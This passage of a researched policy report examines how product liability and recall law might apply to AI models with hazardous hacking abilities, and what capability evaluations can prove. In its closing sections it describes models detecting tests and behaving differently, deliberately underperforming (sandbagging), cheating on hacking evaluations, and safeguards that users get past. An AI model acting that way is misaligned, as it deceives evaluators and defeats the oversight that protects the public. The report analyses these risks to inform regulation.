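On 1 April 2020 the FDA asked manufacturers to withdraw all ranitidine immediately. New studies had shown that NDMA in some products increased over time and with storage above room temperature. PharmTech's *FDA Removes Ranitidine Products from Market* (2020) reports that many of the samples were acceptable, but the agency did not know how long or in what conditions the pills on sale had been stored. A pill that passed a laboratory test might therefore fail it after months of storage in the heat.

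Valisure was badly wrong about the quantity of NDMA but right that ranitidine could produce it. The FDA investigated the suspicion and acted on its own measurements. If it had rejected the petition because of the flawed method, it might have missed a contaminant that exceeded the agency's own limit in some pills, and accepting the figure of three million nanograms would have frightened patients with a result caused largely by the heat of the test oven.

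Those measurements did not show that ranitidine had given anyone cancer, and the people who sued needed evidence that it could do so. In December 2022 Judge Robin Rosenberg, who was handling the federal lawsuits in Florida, excluded the claimants' experts on this question and gave judgment for the companies. The experts had relied largely on studies of people exposed to NDMA in other ways, such as eating processed meat or breathing fumes in rubber factories. They had not identified a dose at which ranitidine could cause cancer. The recall had prompted ten epidemiological studies of the drug, but Rosenberg found that no one outside the litigation had published a conclusion that it caused any cancer.

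Nearly 75,000 people also sued in Delaware, where a judge agreed in 2024 to let a new group of experts testify. The Delaware Supreme Court reversed that decision in July 2025. It held that experts may use research on NDMA only if they can reliably connect it to ranitidine, by showing that the people studied had NDMA exposure comparable to that of people who took the drug. In April 2026 the Delaware Superior Court dismissed every case filed before 1 December 2025 (*In re: Zantac (Ranitidine) Litigation*, 2026). People who sued later can still offer new evidence.

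Other judges might have been less strict. The federal claimants appealed to the Eleventh Circuit, which had not ruled when the Delaware cases were dismissed. At a hearing in October 2025, one of its judges, Adalberto Jordan, suggested that some of Rosenberg's criticisms were matters for a jury. "Not every reliability deficiency leads to exclusion," he said, according to Courthouse News. In July 2026 the Eleventh Circuit (2026) upheld the exclusion of two experts in a separate case against the defence company Lockheed Martin. But that month the Second Circuit found that a lower court had wrongly excluded the claimants' experts in a dispute about Tylenol use in pregnancy and autism, according to Law360's *2nd Circ. Says Tylenol Maker Must Face Autism, ADHD Suits*.

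The Zantac lawsuits were expensive even though the evidence of injury was weak. In October 2024 GSK agreed to pay $2.3 billion to settle cases without admitting liability, Fortune (2024) reported. Boehringer Ingelheim, which also sold the drug, went to trial and said that claimants had failed to prove their case against it before nine juries, according to Bloomberg Government's *Zantac Suits Tossed by Delaware Judge for Flawed Cancer Link*. An inaccurate outside test can badly damage a company, so regulators have good reason to repeat outside tests quickly and publish the results.

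### Volkswagen's diesel cars

Volkswagen's diesel cars had the opposite problem, because the official laboratory test made them look much cleaner than they were. In 2013 researchers at West Virginia University tested three diesel cars on American roads for the International Council on Clean Transportation, a non-profit research group. They used portable equipment in each car to measure its exhaust on motorways, in cities and in the hills. They also drove one car from Los Angeles to Seattle and back.

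Thompson and colleagues published their results in May 2014. They compared each car's emissions of nitrogen oxides, which irritate the lungs and contribute to smog, with the US legal limit. A Volkswagen Jetta emitted 15 to 35 times the limit, and a Volkswagen Passat emitted 5 to 20 times the limit. The third car, a BMW, generally stayed within the limit except on a hilly rural route.

Both Volkswagens met the limit in the official test, which was run on rollers in a California laboratory. The researchers could not tell from the road results why the cars did worse on the road. The two cars may have had faulty parts, or their emissions controls may have worked poorly on hills and in traffic. The researchers had tested only one car of each type, and they limited their conclusions to those cars.

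The results were still enough for the California Air Resources Board (CARB) and the US Environmental Protection Agency (EPA) to question Volkswagen. The company blamed technical problems and unexpected driving conditions. In December 2014 it began a voluntary recall of nearly 500,000 cars for a software update that it said would solve the problem.

In May 2015, CARB began testing updated cars in the laboratory and on the road to check whether the repair worked, and found that their road emissions were still far too high. Its engineers also changed the laboratory test by repeating one part of the official driving cycle. Emissions rose as the car kept running, even though the exhaust system was warm enough to work properly.

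Volkswagen's explanations did not account for these results. The regulators told the company that they would not approve its 2016 diesel models for sale until it could explain the results, and on 3 September 2015 Volkswagen admitted that its cars contained software designed to recognise the official test. In a notice of violation on 18 September, the EPA said that the software monitored steering wheel position, speed, air pressure and how long the engine had been running. If these matched the official test, the car used its full emissions controls, and otherwise it reduced them. According to the EPA, about 482,000 cars in the United States had the software and could emit up to 40 times the legal limit.

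Although this case arose under the Clean Air Act, which has different triggers from product safety law, the evidence developed in a similar order. Thompson and colleagues had measured the emissions accurately without discovering the cause. Their results from two Volkswagens could not have proved that the company had cheated on hundreds of thousands of cars, but they gave regulators a reason to investigate. Volkswagen admitted cheating 16 months later, after further tests and a threat to block new sales.

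For most of that time, Volkswagen could point to the official test that its cars had passed, and later to a recall that was supposed to have fixed them. CARB then tested the repaired cars in conditions that the software did not recognise as a test, and found that the recall had failed. An AI model that behaves differently when it detects an evaluation can present a similar difficulty.

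## Does product law cover a hazardous AI capability?

Product law covers AI software most easily when the software is part of a physical product, such as a car, or when someone has already suffered harm. The office assistant in the researcher's letter meets neither condition. It runs on a remote server and works as its developer intended, and any harm would come from a criminal who used it to attack a bank. American and European law treat these obstacles differently.

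### Is software a product?

The Consumer Product Safety Act defines a consumer product as an "article", or a component of one, that companies make or sell for consumers to use at home, at school, in recreation or otherwise. The Act does not mention software, and the word "article" suggests a physical thing. The Consumer Product Safety Commission (CPSC) can deal with software inside a physical product, since a faulty program in an oven can start a fire as a faulty switch can. It is much less clear whether the Act covers a chatbot that a consumer opens in a browser.

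Even if it did, the office assistant would probably fall outside the Act, which generally excludes goods that companies do not customarily sell to consumers. The Act also defines a risk of injury as a risk of death, personal injury, or serious or frequent illness, which does not include theft from a bank.

Tort law, under which injured people sue for compensation, defines "product" more flexibly. The American Law Institute, a body of judges, lawyers and scholars, summarises American case law in Restatements, which courts often follow but do not have to. Section 19 of its *Restatement (Third) of Torts: Products Liability* (1998) defines a product as tangible personal property that a business distributes for use or consumption. Other things can count if people distribute and use them in a similar enough way.

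Courts have long distinguished between an object and the ideas in it. In *Winter v. G.P. Putnam's Sons* (1991), a federal appeals court ruled against two mushroom pickers who had relied on an encyclopedia and needed liver transplants as a result. The court held that the information in the book was not a product. It contrasted the book with aeronautical charts, which other courts had treated as products, and suggested that software that fails to do what it was designed for might also be a product.

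Megan Garcia sued Character.AI, a chatbot service, after her teenage son had long conversations on it and killed himself. In May 2025 a federal judge in Florida allowed her claim of defective design to proceed and rejected the argument that software can never be a product, according to Chambers' *Product Liability and Safety 2026* (2026). The judge's reasoning applied to the app's design, not to the ideas expressed in its conversations. The judge also rejected the company's free speech defence, "at least for now" (Associated Press, 2025). Character.AI has since settled, according to *The lawsuits that could give AI its Big Tobacco moment* (Stan, 2026), so no appeal court reviewed her ruling.

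Other judges may disagree with her. In March 2026 a California jury found Meta and YouTube negligent for designing addictive features that harmed young users, but the court declined to extend product liability law to those features, according to SCOCAblog's *The platform is the product*. The claimant could still win, because a company can be negligent without selling a product.

Further rulings may come from San Francisco, where a court coordinated twelve cases against OpenAI in February 2026. The claimants allege that ChatGPT reinforced delusions, endorsed suicidal thoughts and told people how to harm themselves, according to National Law Review's *California Superior Court Consolidates Product Liability Actions Against OpenAI* (2026). *AI Companies Could Be Liable for Violence Inspired by Their Chatbots* (2026) explains that in one lawsuit against OpenAI, the Raine family argues that ChatGPT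 was less safe than an ordinary customer would expect. These claimants say the product harmed its user, so their cases resemble ordinary product claims more than a case about a hacker would.

The European Union's *Directive 2024/2853* (2024) makes manufacturers pay for harm from defective products even if they were not careless, and it covers software whether it runs on the buyer's own device or in the cloud. Software developers, including AI system providers, should count as manufacturers, according to the recitals in EU Monitor's *Considerations on COM(2022)495*. The Directive excludes free and open-source software developed or supplied outside a commercial activity. Member states must put the Directive into national law by 9 December 2026, according to EU Monitor's *Directive 2024/2853*, and it applies to products placed on the market or put into service after that date.

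### Knives and magnets

Under CPSC regulations, a knife's sharpness is not a defect, even though a knife can kill, because a knife has to be sharp to work and its usefulness outweighs the risk. A model's ability to find software flaws is similar, since defenders need it as well as attackers do. But the CPSC decided in a long dispute over magnets that a product can be defective because of a feature it needs to work.

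Zen Magnets, a company in Colorado, sold sets of small, very strong magnetic balls that adults could build into shapes. Some children swallowed magnets of this kind, and two magnets that attract each other across loops of the bowel can make holes in it. From 2009 to 2018, such magnets from all sellers were involved in two deaths and an estimated 4,500 or more emergency hospital cases in the United States, according to CPSC's *Ingestion of High-Powered Magnetic Balls and Magnetic Cubes Poses Serious Risk* (2021). In 2012 the agency's lawyers began cases against three companies to force a recall, and all but Zen settled.

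Administrative judge Dean Metry ruled mostly in Zen's favour in March 2016. He accepted that swallowing the magnets could kill. But under the CPSC's regulations a design defect may exist if the risk comes from the "operation or use" of a product, and in CPSC's *Decision and Order* he held that swallowing magnets was misuse. He contrasted them with the Worm Gett'r, a set of electrified rods that drove worms out of the ground and could electrocute people who used it as intended. He ordered Zen to offer refunds only for magnets it had sold without warnings or recommended for children as young as 12.

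The Commission overturned this decision in October 2017 by three votes to one. CPSC's *Final Decision and Order* (2017) held that a product can be defective solely because of reasonably foreseeable misuse. The commissioners first considered whether the product's characteristics created a risk of injury, and then whether the product needed those characteristics to work. The Commission can find a defect without further analysis if the product does not need them. If it does, or if finding a defect would take the product off the market, the Commission must weigh the risk against the product's usefulness to consumers.

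The magnets would be useless if they were not magnetic, so the Commission had to weigh their usefulness against the risk, and it found that the risk was greater. It also rejected warnings as a solution, partly because 69% of the children who swallowed magnets would not have seen a warning. The fourth commissioner, Buerkle (2017), disagreed with the majority's reading of the rules, arguing in *Opinion of Acting Chairman Buerkle Concurring in Part and Dissenting in Part* that the regulation did not tacitly define "use" to include misuse.

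Zen then went to federal court. In *Zen Magnets, LLC v. Consumer Product Safety Commission* (2018), Judge R. Brooke Jackson of the District of Colorado upheld the Commission's reading of its regulation and its finding of a defect, but he reversed the order because he found that one commissioner's public remarks about Zen had shown bias. The Tenth Circuit's 2020 decision in the same case rejected the finding of bias and did not review the finding of a defect. In August 2021, nine years after it had begun the case, the Commission announced a mandatory recall of 10 million magnets.

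The precedent is useful to regulators but not very secure. Judge Jackson gave the CPSC's interpretation of its own regulation "controlling weight", and the Supreme Court limited that kind of deference in *Kisor v. Wilkie* (2019). A court that interpreted the regulation without deferring to the CPSC might agree with Metry and Buerkle.

### What if the user is a criminal?

Under the Commission's test, a weak safeguard is easier to call a defect than a hazardous capability is. A filter that anyone can talk their way past does not make the office assistant more useful, so a regulator could find the filter defective without weighing benefits against risks. But the model's skill at finding flaws is part of what makes it useful, so a regulator would have to weigh its value to defenders against its marginal risk, meaning what it adds to the tools that attackers already have.

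A model may still be defective when users jailbreak it deliberately. In *Southland Mower* (1980), a federal appeals court reviewed a CPSC rule requiring lawnmowers to have safety shields that users could not easily defeat. A manufacturer objected that people who removed a shield had chosen to take the risk. The court upheld that requirement, finding no evidence that these people understood the danger accurately.

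But neither the mower case nor the magnet case involved a user who wanted to hurt someone else. A person who removes a mower's shield mostly endangers himself, and a child who swallows a magnet means no harm. Firearms would raise the question of intentional harm to others more often than any other product, but Congress excluded them from the Consumer Product Safety Act.

In tort law, a stranger's crime can relieve a careless company of liability for the resulting harm, but generally not if the risk of such a crime is what made the company's conduct careless. For example, a bank that leaves its vault open can hardly avoid liability for its customers' losses by blaming the thief.

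Lawsuits over a mass shooting at Florida State University in April 2025 raise this issue for AI. The plaintiffs in one suit say that the alleged gunman asked ChatGPT when the student union was busiest, and that OpenAI should have built in a way to alert someone that police might need to investigate, according to PBS News' *Lawsuit accuses ChatGPT of helping gunman plan FSU mass shooting*. OpenAI asked a federal court to dismiss three of the suits, arguing that chatbots are not liable for the criminal use of factual information and that ChatGPT is not a product, as Law360's *OpenAI Asserts ChatGPT Not Liable For 'Third Party' Crime* reports. OpenAI also said that it could not have known what the gunman planned and had no duty to warn anyone, according to Law360's *OpenAI Says ChatGPT Not Liable For FSU Shooter's Crimes*.

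A model would contribute much more to a crime by writing a working attack on a bank's software, which few people can do, than by providing the times when a student union is busy, which anyone can learn by standing outside it. If a researcher had written to the developer about exactly this risk of an attack, the developer would also find it harder to claim that it could not have known.

Other cases may help settle the question. Rinkerman (2026) reports that Florida's attorney general has opened a criminal investigation into OpenAI and has sued the company and its chief executive, Sam Altman, in the first such lawsuit by a state. In California, a federal judge allowed a lawsuit over a murder-suicide to continue, in which a man allegedly influenced by ChatGPT killed his mother and then himself. The ruling concerned the lawsuit's overlap with state court cases and did not decide whether ChatGPT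 is a product, according to Daily Journal's *OpenAI federal wrongful death suit over chatbot role won't be halted* (2026).

Kierans, Rittichier and colleagues (2025) argue for a stricter rule in *Catastrophic Liability*. They say AI companies should be responsible for misuse of their systems, just as the operator of a nuclear plant remains liable for harm caused by third parties if its security was inadequate. The comparison works better for failed safeguards than for capabilities, because a plant operator is liable under this rule for guarding dangerous material badly, not simply for having it.

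### Recalls by software update

Vehicle recall law already applies to software. In December 2023 Tesla recalled 2,031,220 cars, nearly all of those it had sold in the United States, because of Autosteer, a driver-assistance feature. Autosteer keeps a car in its lane, but the driver must pay attention and be ready to take over. After investigating for more than two years, NHTSA concluded that Tesla's controls did too little to stop drivers from relying on Autosteer instead of watching the road.

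Tesla did not agree with the agency's analysis but carried out the recall. It sent the cars a free update over the internet that made the warnings more prominent and could suspend a driver's access to Autosteer after repeated misuse. In April 2024 NHTSA opened an investigation into whether the remedy was adequate, because some of the updated cars had crashed.

Waymo, which operates self-driving taxis, recalled 1,212 vehicles in May 2025 because their software could let them hit chains, gates and similar barriers. In December 2025 it recalled 3,067 because they could drive past school buses that had stopped with their lights flashing. Both times the remedy was new software, which Waymo had already installed throughout its fleet when it filed the recall. The school district in Austin, Texas, reported that Waymo's taxis were still passing its stopped buses after the second update. Waymo recalled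 its software again in 2026.

Tesla's recall shows that a regulator can treat weak protection against misuse as a defect and accept a remote update as the remedy. But the regulated product was a car, so the companies could not argue that software falls outside the law. NHTSA could also judge the software against a well-defined task. Everyone agrees that a taxi should stop for a school bus, and learning to do so doesn't make the taxi less useful to anyone.

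Unlike driving software, a general-purpose model has no single task and no equivalent of a traffic code that describes what it should do. Making it worse at finding software flaws would also make it less useful to people defending software against attacks. The Tesla and Waymo vehicles were directly involved in the crashes, whereas a model's answer does no damage until somebody acts on it or connects the model to another system.

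### Staying in service after a warning

Suppose the software company reads the researcher's letter and does nothing, and a criminal later uses the assistant to attack a hospital, injuring a patient. Section 10 of the Restatement would make a seller liable for failing to warn people after a sale if a reasonable seller would have warned them. That depends on four conditions:

- The seller knows, or reasonably should know, that the product poses a substantial risk of harm to people or property.
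- The seller can identify the people who need the warning and can reasonably assume that they do not know about the risk.
- The warning can reach them, and they can act on it.
- The risk is great enough to justify the burden of giving the warning.

The software company can easily email its customers, but most of them are not in danger. The hospital may not be a customer, and the criminal already knows what the assistant can do. Warning the developer would be more useful, because the developer can repair the safeguard.

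Section 11, on recalls, is much narrower. A seller is liable for failing to recall a product only if a government directive specifically required the recall or the seller began one voluntarily. In either case, the seller must also have failed to use reasonable care in carrying it out. The Restatement argues that otherwise every safety improvement might oblige a manufacturer to recall all its older products, and that regulators are better placed than courts to judge when a recall is necessary.

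Under section 11, a company may be liable for carrying out a voluntary recall carelessly, but not for ignoring the researcher's letter. A company that ignores the letter can still be liable if the product was defective when sold. Some states go further than the Restatement. In California, a jury can find a manufacturer negligent for not recalling or repairing a product it learned was dangerous, even if no regulator told it to act.

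Section 11 was written for sellers that have already parted with the product, so it fits open weights better than a model the developer runs on its own servers. In the second case the developer still has the model, and each answer is a new act of supply. A court might therefore treat the months after the letter as continued sales of a product with a known defect, or as ordinary negligence, without needing to consider the rule on recalls.

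An AI company would have a weak defence if it argued that other AI companies also ignore such letters. Kierans and colleagues describe a 1932 case about a tugboat without a working radio receiver. Tugboats commonly had none, but the court still found a breach of duty because a radio cost so little compared with the lost cargo.

German law expects more of manufacturers after a sale. German courts have used the general negligence rule in section 823 of the Civil Code to develop a duty to monitor products already in use. A manufacturer must keep track of complaints, accidents and new research, and respond if a danger appears. In 1986 the Federal Court of Justice extended this duty to some accessories made by other companies, in a case about a fairing that made a Honda motorcycle unstable. By analogy, the developer of a model might have to monitor what app makers do with it.

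The manufacturer's duty depends on the danger. In a 2008 case about electric care beds, the same court held that a warning can be enough and that manufacturers do not always have to pay for repairs. They may have to do more if users cannot judge the danger from a warning, or might ignore it and endanger others. A hacker would ignore a warning, so a German court might expect the developer to block the dangerous use or withdraw the model without waiting for an official order. But section 823 protects interests such as life, health and property, so claims for purely financial loss generally need another legal basis.

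### What changes under the EU Directive?

According to the European Parliament's *Liability for defective products*, a product is defective under the new Directive if it is less safe than people are entitled to expect or than the law requires. Courts must take account of reasonably foreseeable use. Under the recitals, this includes misuse that is not unreasonable in the circumstances, such as a machine operator losing concentration or the behaviour of children. That would cover a child swallowing magnets, but it is harder to apply to a criminal who jailbreaks a model.

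If a court finds a defect, a third party's crime does little to reduce the manufacturer's liability. The Directive does not allow a court to reduce liability on the ground that a third party also contributed to the damage, for example by exploiting a weakness in the product's security.

Under the 1985 rules, courts assessed a product mainly by the standards of the day it went on the market. The new Directive extends the assessment to cover the time the product remains under the manufacturer's control, which includes being able to supply software updates. A manufacturer cannot escape liability by showing that the defect appeared later if its own update, or its failure to supply one needed for safety, caused the defect. A developer that left a filter unrepaired after the researcher's letter would have a weak defence.

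The same rules can make an app maker liable. EUbusiness explains that a company that substantially modifies a product outside the original manufacturer's control takes on the manufacturer's liability. Fine-tuning could be such a modification. Even without one, an app maker that builds a model into its own product can be liable as that product's manufacturer, while the model's developer can be liable for a defective component. A substantial change also counts as a new release, so the new rules cover an older model if its developer substantially updates it after 9 December 2026.

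Hosts face less risk of liability if they count as distributors. A distributor becomes liable if the injured person cannot identify a responsible company in the EU and the distributor fails to name one, or its own supplier, within a month of being asked. A host that promptly names a developer established in the EU would normally avoid liability under the Directive, even if it had kept the model available after a warning. An online platform that acts like a manufacturer, importer or distributor can be liable as one.

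Courts must also consider any recall or other safety measure when they decide whether a product was defective, although under the recitals a recall does not by itself create a presumption of a defect. In American federal courts, Rule 407 of the Federal Rules of Evidence generally prevents claimants from using safety measures taken after an injury to prove that the product was defective. The rule is meant to avoid discouraging repairs. A company in Europe might hesitate to withdraw a model if it expected the withdrawal to count against it, but leaving a dangerous model running could lead to more claims.

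The bank in the researcher's letter could not claim under the Directive, because only individuals can, and only for death, injury, medically recognised psychological harm, damage to property, or the loss of data that they do not use professionally. The hospital patient might have a claim. Neither could use the Directive to have the model withdrawn before an attack, because it deals only with compensation.

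### The AI LEAD Act

Congress could settle the American argument over whether AI is a product. Senators Dick Durbin, a Democrat, and Josh Hawley, a Republican, introduced the AI LEAD Act in September 2025. The bill, the U.S. Senate's *S. 2937* (2025), would create a federal system of product liability for AI, with separate sections on developers and deployers. Durbin and Hawley's summary, *Aligning Incentives for Leadership, Excellence, and Advancement in Development (AI LEAD) Act*, defines an AI system to include any software that can make or facilitate predictions, recommendations, actions or decisions, which would easily cover a chatbot.

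Under the proposed AI LEAD Act, a developer could be liable for a defective design, inadequate warnings, a broken promise about the product or an unreasonably dangerous product. A deployer, as the bill defines the term, would be liable if it substantially modified or intentionally misused the system, according to PolicySoup's *AI LEAD Act*. An app maker that fine-tuned a model might therefore be liable, while one that kept an unmodified model in service after a warning might not. A similar bill, the Illinois General Assembly's *Artificial Intelligence Design Requirements Act* (2026), would treat deployers that substantially modify or intentionally misuse a system as developers.

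The federal bill's definition of harm is broader than the Consumer Product Safety Act's and includes mental anguish and emotional distress. The bill would also apply to lawsuits filed after it became law even if the harm occurred earlier, which the National Law Review says could be unfair to defendants. Reason's *Josh Hawley and Democrat Allies Target AI* criticises the bill for forcing companies to spend time and money on precautions at the expense of American leadership in AI, and says it is unlikely to pass as written. PolicySoup lists the bill as still in committee.

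Claims against developers under the bill depend on harm, so the researcher's letter would probably not give anyone grounds to sue by itself. If an attack followed, the letter would be strong evidence that the company had known about the risk.

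## What can an evaluation prove about an AI model?

An evaluation can show that a model completed certain tasks under certain conditions. This alone does not show that the model is dangerous enough to withdraw. To justify withdrawal, people must also be able to access the capability, it must give them something they could not easily get elsewhere, and someone must be likely to use it for harm.

### From a score to a danger

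Different kinds of test address different parts of this argument. The researcher who wrote to the software company has addressed about half of it.

| What has to be true | How people test it | What the researcher has found |
|---|---|---|
| The model can do the task. | Capability benchmarks, which are fixed sets of tasks with a scoring rule | The model wrote code to attack a bank's software, though someone still has to check that the code works. |
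| A user can reach the ability despite the safeguards. | Safeguard testing, in which experts try to get past the protections | The researcher reached it through the office assistant. |
| The model adds to what people can do with other tools. | Human uplift studies, which compare people who have the model with people who don't, and tests of rival models | Nothing yet |
| Someone is likely to use it to cause harm. | Monitoring of real use, and forecasts | Nothing yet |

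A strong result on one question can't make up for a gap on another. Testers often switch off a model's safeguards to measure its full ability, so a high score is little evidence of what an ordinary customer could do. The UK's AI Security Institute (AISI), a government body, tested the hacking ability of OpenAI's GPT-5.5 separately from its safeguards. AISI warned that the public could not necessarily access the ability it measured, according to Digital Watch's *GPT-5.5 ranks among strongest models in UK cyber evaluation*.

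### Testing what Mythos could do

Anthropic announced Claude Mythos Preview in April 2026 and gave it to selected organisations so they could secure their software. AISI's *Our evaluation of Claude Mythos Preview’s cyber capabilities* describes two kinds of test. In one, the model had to break into a system and retrieve a hidden "flag". Mythos succeeded 73% of the time on expert-level tasks, which no model could complete before April 2025.

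The second test was a simulated company network called The Last Ones. A full attack on it takes 32 steps, and AISI estimates that a human expert would need about 20 hours. Mythos was the first model to complete the whole attack, which it did in three of its ten attempts. It completed 22 steps on average, and the next best model, Claude Opus 4.6, completed 16.

AISI concluded that Mythos could attack small, weakly defended business networks on its own once given access. The simulated network had no defenders or defensive software, and setting off alarms carried no penalty. AISI therefore could not say whether Mythos would succeed against a well-defended target.

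A few weeks later GPT-5.5 completed the same attack in two of ten attempts, and Axios' *OpenAI isn't far behind Mythos' hacking powers* (2026) called it nearly as good as Mythos. Ten attempts are too few to show which model is better, because two models that each had a 25% chance of success would get different scores in about four out of five such comparisons.

*Are Mythos’ cyber capabilities overhyped?* (2026), by the research group Epoch AI, drew on much more evidence. It combined about 15 benchmarks into one index and compared Mythos with the trend since early 2025. Mythos was about seven months ahead of the trend, with a 90% confidence interval of 3 to 13 months. GPT-5.5 was about three months ahead, with an interval of one to five.

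Most of those benchmarks measure how well a model exploits a flaw it has been told about. The evidence on finding new flaws was harder to interpret. The number of serious flaws recorded among 21 organisations was 142% above the 2025 level in April and 262% above it in May. But Anthropic had offered up to $100 million in credits for using Mythos, and earlier models might have found many of the same flaws if someone had spent as much on running them. Mythos found one minor flaw and raised four false alarms in curl, a heavily audited piece of software that AI tools had already scanned.

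Epoch AI concluded that Mythos was a large advance in exploiting flaws, but that its advantage in finding them on a fixed budget was unclear. A regulator seeking to withdraw a model like Mythos would therefore have a stronger case based on its ability to exploit flaws than on its ability to find them. The researcher alleges both abilities in the letter, and the developer should check them separately.

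### Compared with what?

Withdrawing a model prevents only the harm that attackers could not cause by other means, known as its marginal risk, so testers also need to examine the alternatives.

The Chinese company Moonshot AI released its model Kimi K3 on 16 July 2026 and planned to publish the weights by 27 July. Between those dates, AISI and its American counterpart, the Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI), published their joint test, *UK AISI / CAISI Preliminary Assessment of Kimi K3's Cyber Capabilities* (2026). Kimi K3 completed The Last Ones in one of ten attempts, and its safeguards did not stop it from trying to develop exploits.

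That result would have been a first in April, but by July four publicly released models had already completed the attack, the best two in six and seven of ten attempts. The testers also used ExploitBench, a set of 41 known flaws in the software that runs web code in the Chrome browser. Kimi K3 never achieved the most serious outcome, which is running any code the attacker chooses on the target, while the most capable models did so for 20 of the flaws on average.

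Kimi K3 may still have made some attackers more capable. UK AISI and CAISI tested the American models with their safeguards turned off, but the public versions have them on. An attacker who can't get past those safeguards might do better with a weaker model that doesn't refuse. For that attacker, Kimi K3 should be compared with GLM-5.2, the best open-weight model at hacking as of June. Kimi K3 scored 32% on ExploitBench and averaged 17 steps on The Last Ones, compared with 24% and 11 steps for GLM-5.2.

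Marginal risk also changes over time. In 2026, AISI found that recent open-weight models were about as good at hacking as closed models released four to seven months earlier. Withdrawing a closed model because of its hacking ability may therefore delay the danger by only a matter of months, although defenders can use that time to repair their systems.

Developers use different baselines in their safety policies, which METR, an organisation that evaluates AI models, collects in *Common Elements of Frontier AI Safety Policies* (2025). For biological and chemical weapons, OpenAI asks how much a model helps a novice compared with the tools available in 2021. Google DeepMind compares the expected harm with a baseline without generative AI. Meta asks whether a model would "uniquely enable" a catastrophe.

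A fixed baseline, such as 2021, captures the danger that all models add together. If every developer instead compared its model with its rivals' latest, each could truthfully say that it had added very little, even as the total danger kept growing. A fixed baseline therefore makes sense for deciding which models need strong safeguards. But it is a poor guide to withdrawal, because removing one model does not take attackers back to 2021. It makes more sense to base that decision on what attackers could still use after the withdrawal.

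### Do people do better with the model?

A model may answer difficult questions correctly without being much use to the person asking. Human uplift studies measure how much a model helps people, and the two largest recent ones in biology seem to have conflicting results.

*Measuring Mid-2025 LLM-Assistance on Novice Performance in Biology* (Hong, Kleinman and colleagues, 2026) reports a summer 2025 trial that randomly divided 153 people with little laboratory experience into two groups. One group could use the internet, and the other could also use leading AI models with their safety filters off. Over eight weeks, participants worked alone in a real laboratory on tasks that modelled the steps for making a virus from its genetic sequence. Four of the 77 people with AI completed the core tasks (5.2%), compared with five of the 76 without it (6.6%).

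So few people finished that the trial could easily have missed a moderate effect. Hong and colleagues pooled the results of all the tasks and estimated that AI made success on a typical task about 1.4 times as likely. The plausible range ran from 0.74 times, which would mean that AI made success less likely, to 2.62 times.

Zhang, Knight and colleagues (2026), in *LLM Novice Uplift on Dual-Use, In Silico Biology Tasks*, gave novices biology problems to solve on a computer. Those with AI were 4.16 times as accurate as those with only the internet. The novices with AI also beat the experts on three of the four sets of problems that experts had attempted without AI.

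Part of the explanation is probably that laboratory work takes practical skill that nobody can pick up from a chatbot. Rodriguez, Mak and Admans (2026), in *Why didn't LLMs uplift novices in the lab?*, reexamined the participants' chats and notebooks and found another part. For one task, the original analysis counted 56 people in the AI group as having requested the right materials, but many of them had also requested wrong materials and then used them. Only 29 used both the right materials and the right method in their last attempt, and 12 of those succeeded.

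The models in the trial often gave bad advice, and Rodriguez and colleagues report that 2026 models no longer make several of the same mistakes. The trial is good evidence about mid-2025 models, but it would be weak evidence for keeping a 2026 model on the market.

Even a large uplift doesn't translate directly into harm. Forecasters surveyed for the Forecasting Research Institute's *How Well Did Superforecasters and Experts Predict Wet Lab Skill Uplift* associated a hypothetical repeat of the laboratory trial, in which AI made novices five times as successful, with a doubling of the likelihood of an outbreak caused by people. This is only a forecast, but somebody would still have to want to cause an outbreak, and AI doesn't provide that motive.

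Monitoring provides more direct evidence of what people do. In September 2026 Anthropic described five cases in which scientists had used Claude for risky biological research (Gounder 2026, *Anthropic report*). A developer that received the researcher's letter could search its records for similar requests. Finding some would make the case for acting much stronger, but finding none would be only mildly reassuring, since a careful attacker may disguise a request and nobody can monitor copies of an open-weight model.

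### How a test can mislead

Some errors make a model look safer than it is. Testers may fail to draw out its full ability (weak elicitation). Zhang and colleagues found that the models alone often did better than the novices using them. A limited testing budget can also hide ability. AISI limited each attempt on The Last Ones to 100 million tokens, the small pieces of text that models process. Mythos was still improving as it approached that limit, so an attacker with a bigger budget might get further.

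Other errors make a model look more capable than it is. If test questions leak onto the internet, a model may have learned the answers in training. Zhang and colleagues found that some participants had come across questions from two public benchmarks online, and the researchers stopped collecting data on one of the benchmarks early. A model can also earn a score by exploiting a loophole in the test. In July 2026, AISI reported that it had found cheating in all its evaluations of hacking ability.

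The wording of a prompt can change an evaluation's result in either direction. Rodriguez and colleagues found that the models of mid-2025 gave much less reliable advice when a prompt was poorly written. If the software company's engineers try the researcher's request once, in their own words, and the model refuses, they have not shown that the researcher was wrong. They need to repeat the original request many times and record how often it works.

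A model might also recognise a test and deliberately do badly, which researchers call sandbagging. Unlike Volkswagen's cars, it could do this without anyone having programmed it to. AISI has compared ten methods of detecting sandbagging. Evaluators can also change the test, as CARB did, by making it look more like ordinary use.

Finally, the tested model may not be the one that people are using. Mythos Preview had an early version and a stronger one, which Anthropic gave to outside organisations in April. Epoch AI found that some testers had used the early version, which was close to GPT-5.5, and this partly explains the disagreement over whether Mythos was exceptional. In AISI's first evaluation, Mythos could not complete a second simulated network, Cooling Tower. The April version later completed it in three of ten attempts.

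A benchmark can no longer distinguish between models once several of them score close to the maximum. Epoch AI found that this had hidden some of the gap between Mythos and GPT-5.5. Progress has also been faster than AISI forecast. In November 2025 it estimated that the length of hacking tasks that models could reliably complete was doubling every eight months. By February 2026 it had cut that estimate to 4.7 months, and the next models exceeded that trend too, according to Help Net Security's *AI cyber capability is speeding past earlier projections*.

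### Who may test, and on what terms?

The researcher in the example could only send requests to the office assistant and read its answers. This is black-box access, the most limited of three levels described in *Developing a Framework for Secure Third-Party Access to Frontier AI* (Hurel, Glantz and Cuthbert, 2026). With grey-box access, a tester can also see some of the model's internal workings or fine-tune it. White-box access covers everything, including the weights, the training data and the developer's own findings.

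Giving evaluators more access to a model allows better tests, but it also gives thieves and spies more targets. Developers that sign the EU's code of practice promise outside evaluators "sufficient access", but Hurel and colleagues, whose work Google supported, found no agreed meaning of the term. Charnock and colleagues (2026) reported in *Expanding External Access To Frontier AI Models For Dangerous Capability Evaluations* that outside evaluators had not yet tried white-box testing on any closed model.

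Thorough tests also take time. Charnock and colleagues expect white-box methods to need more than 20 working days, twice as long as the CPSC normally gives a company to investigate a suspected defect. In a post for METR (2026), one of the laboratory trial's organisers explains that it cost $1.9 million and took eight weeks, during which developers launched four new leading models. The organiser proposes running such trials about twice a year and relying on quicker benchmarks in between. That works only if developers can tighten a model's safeguards after release if a trial reveals a hazard, so it doesn't suit models with open weights.

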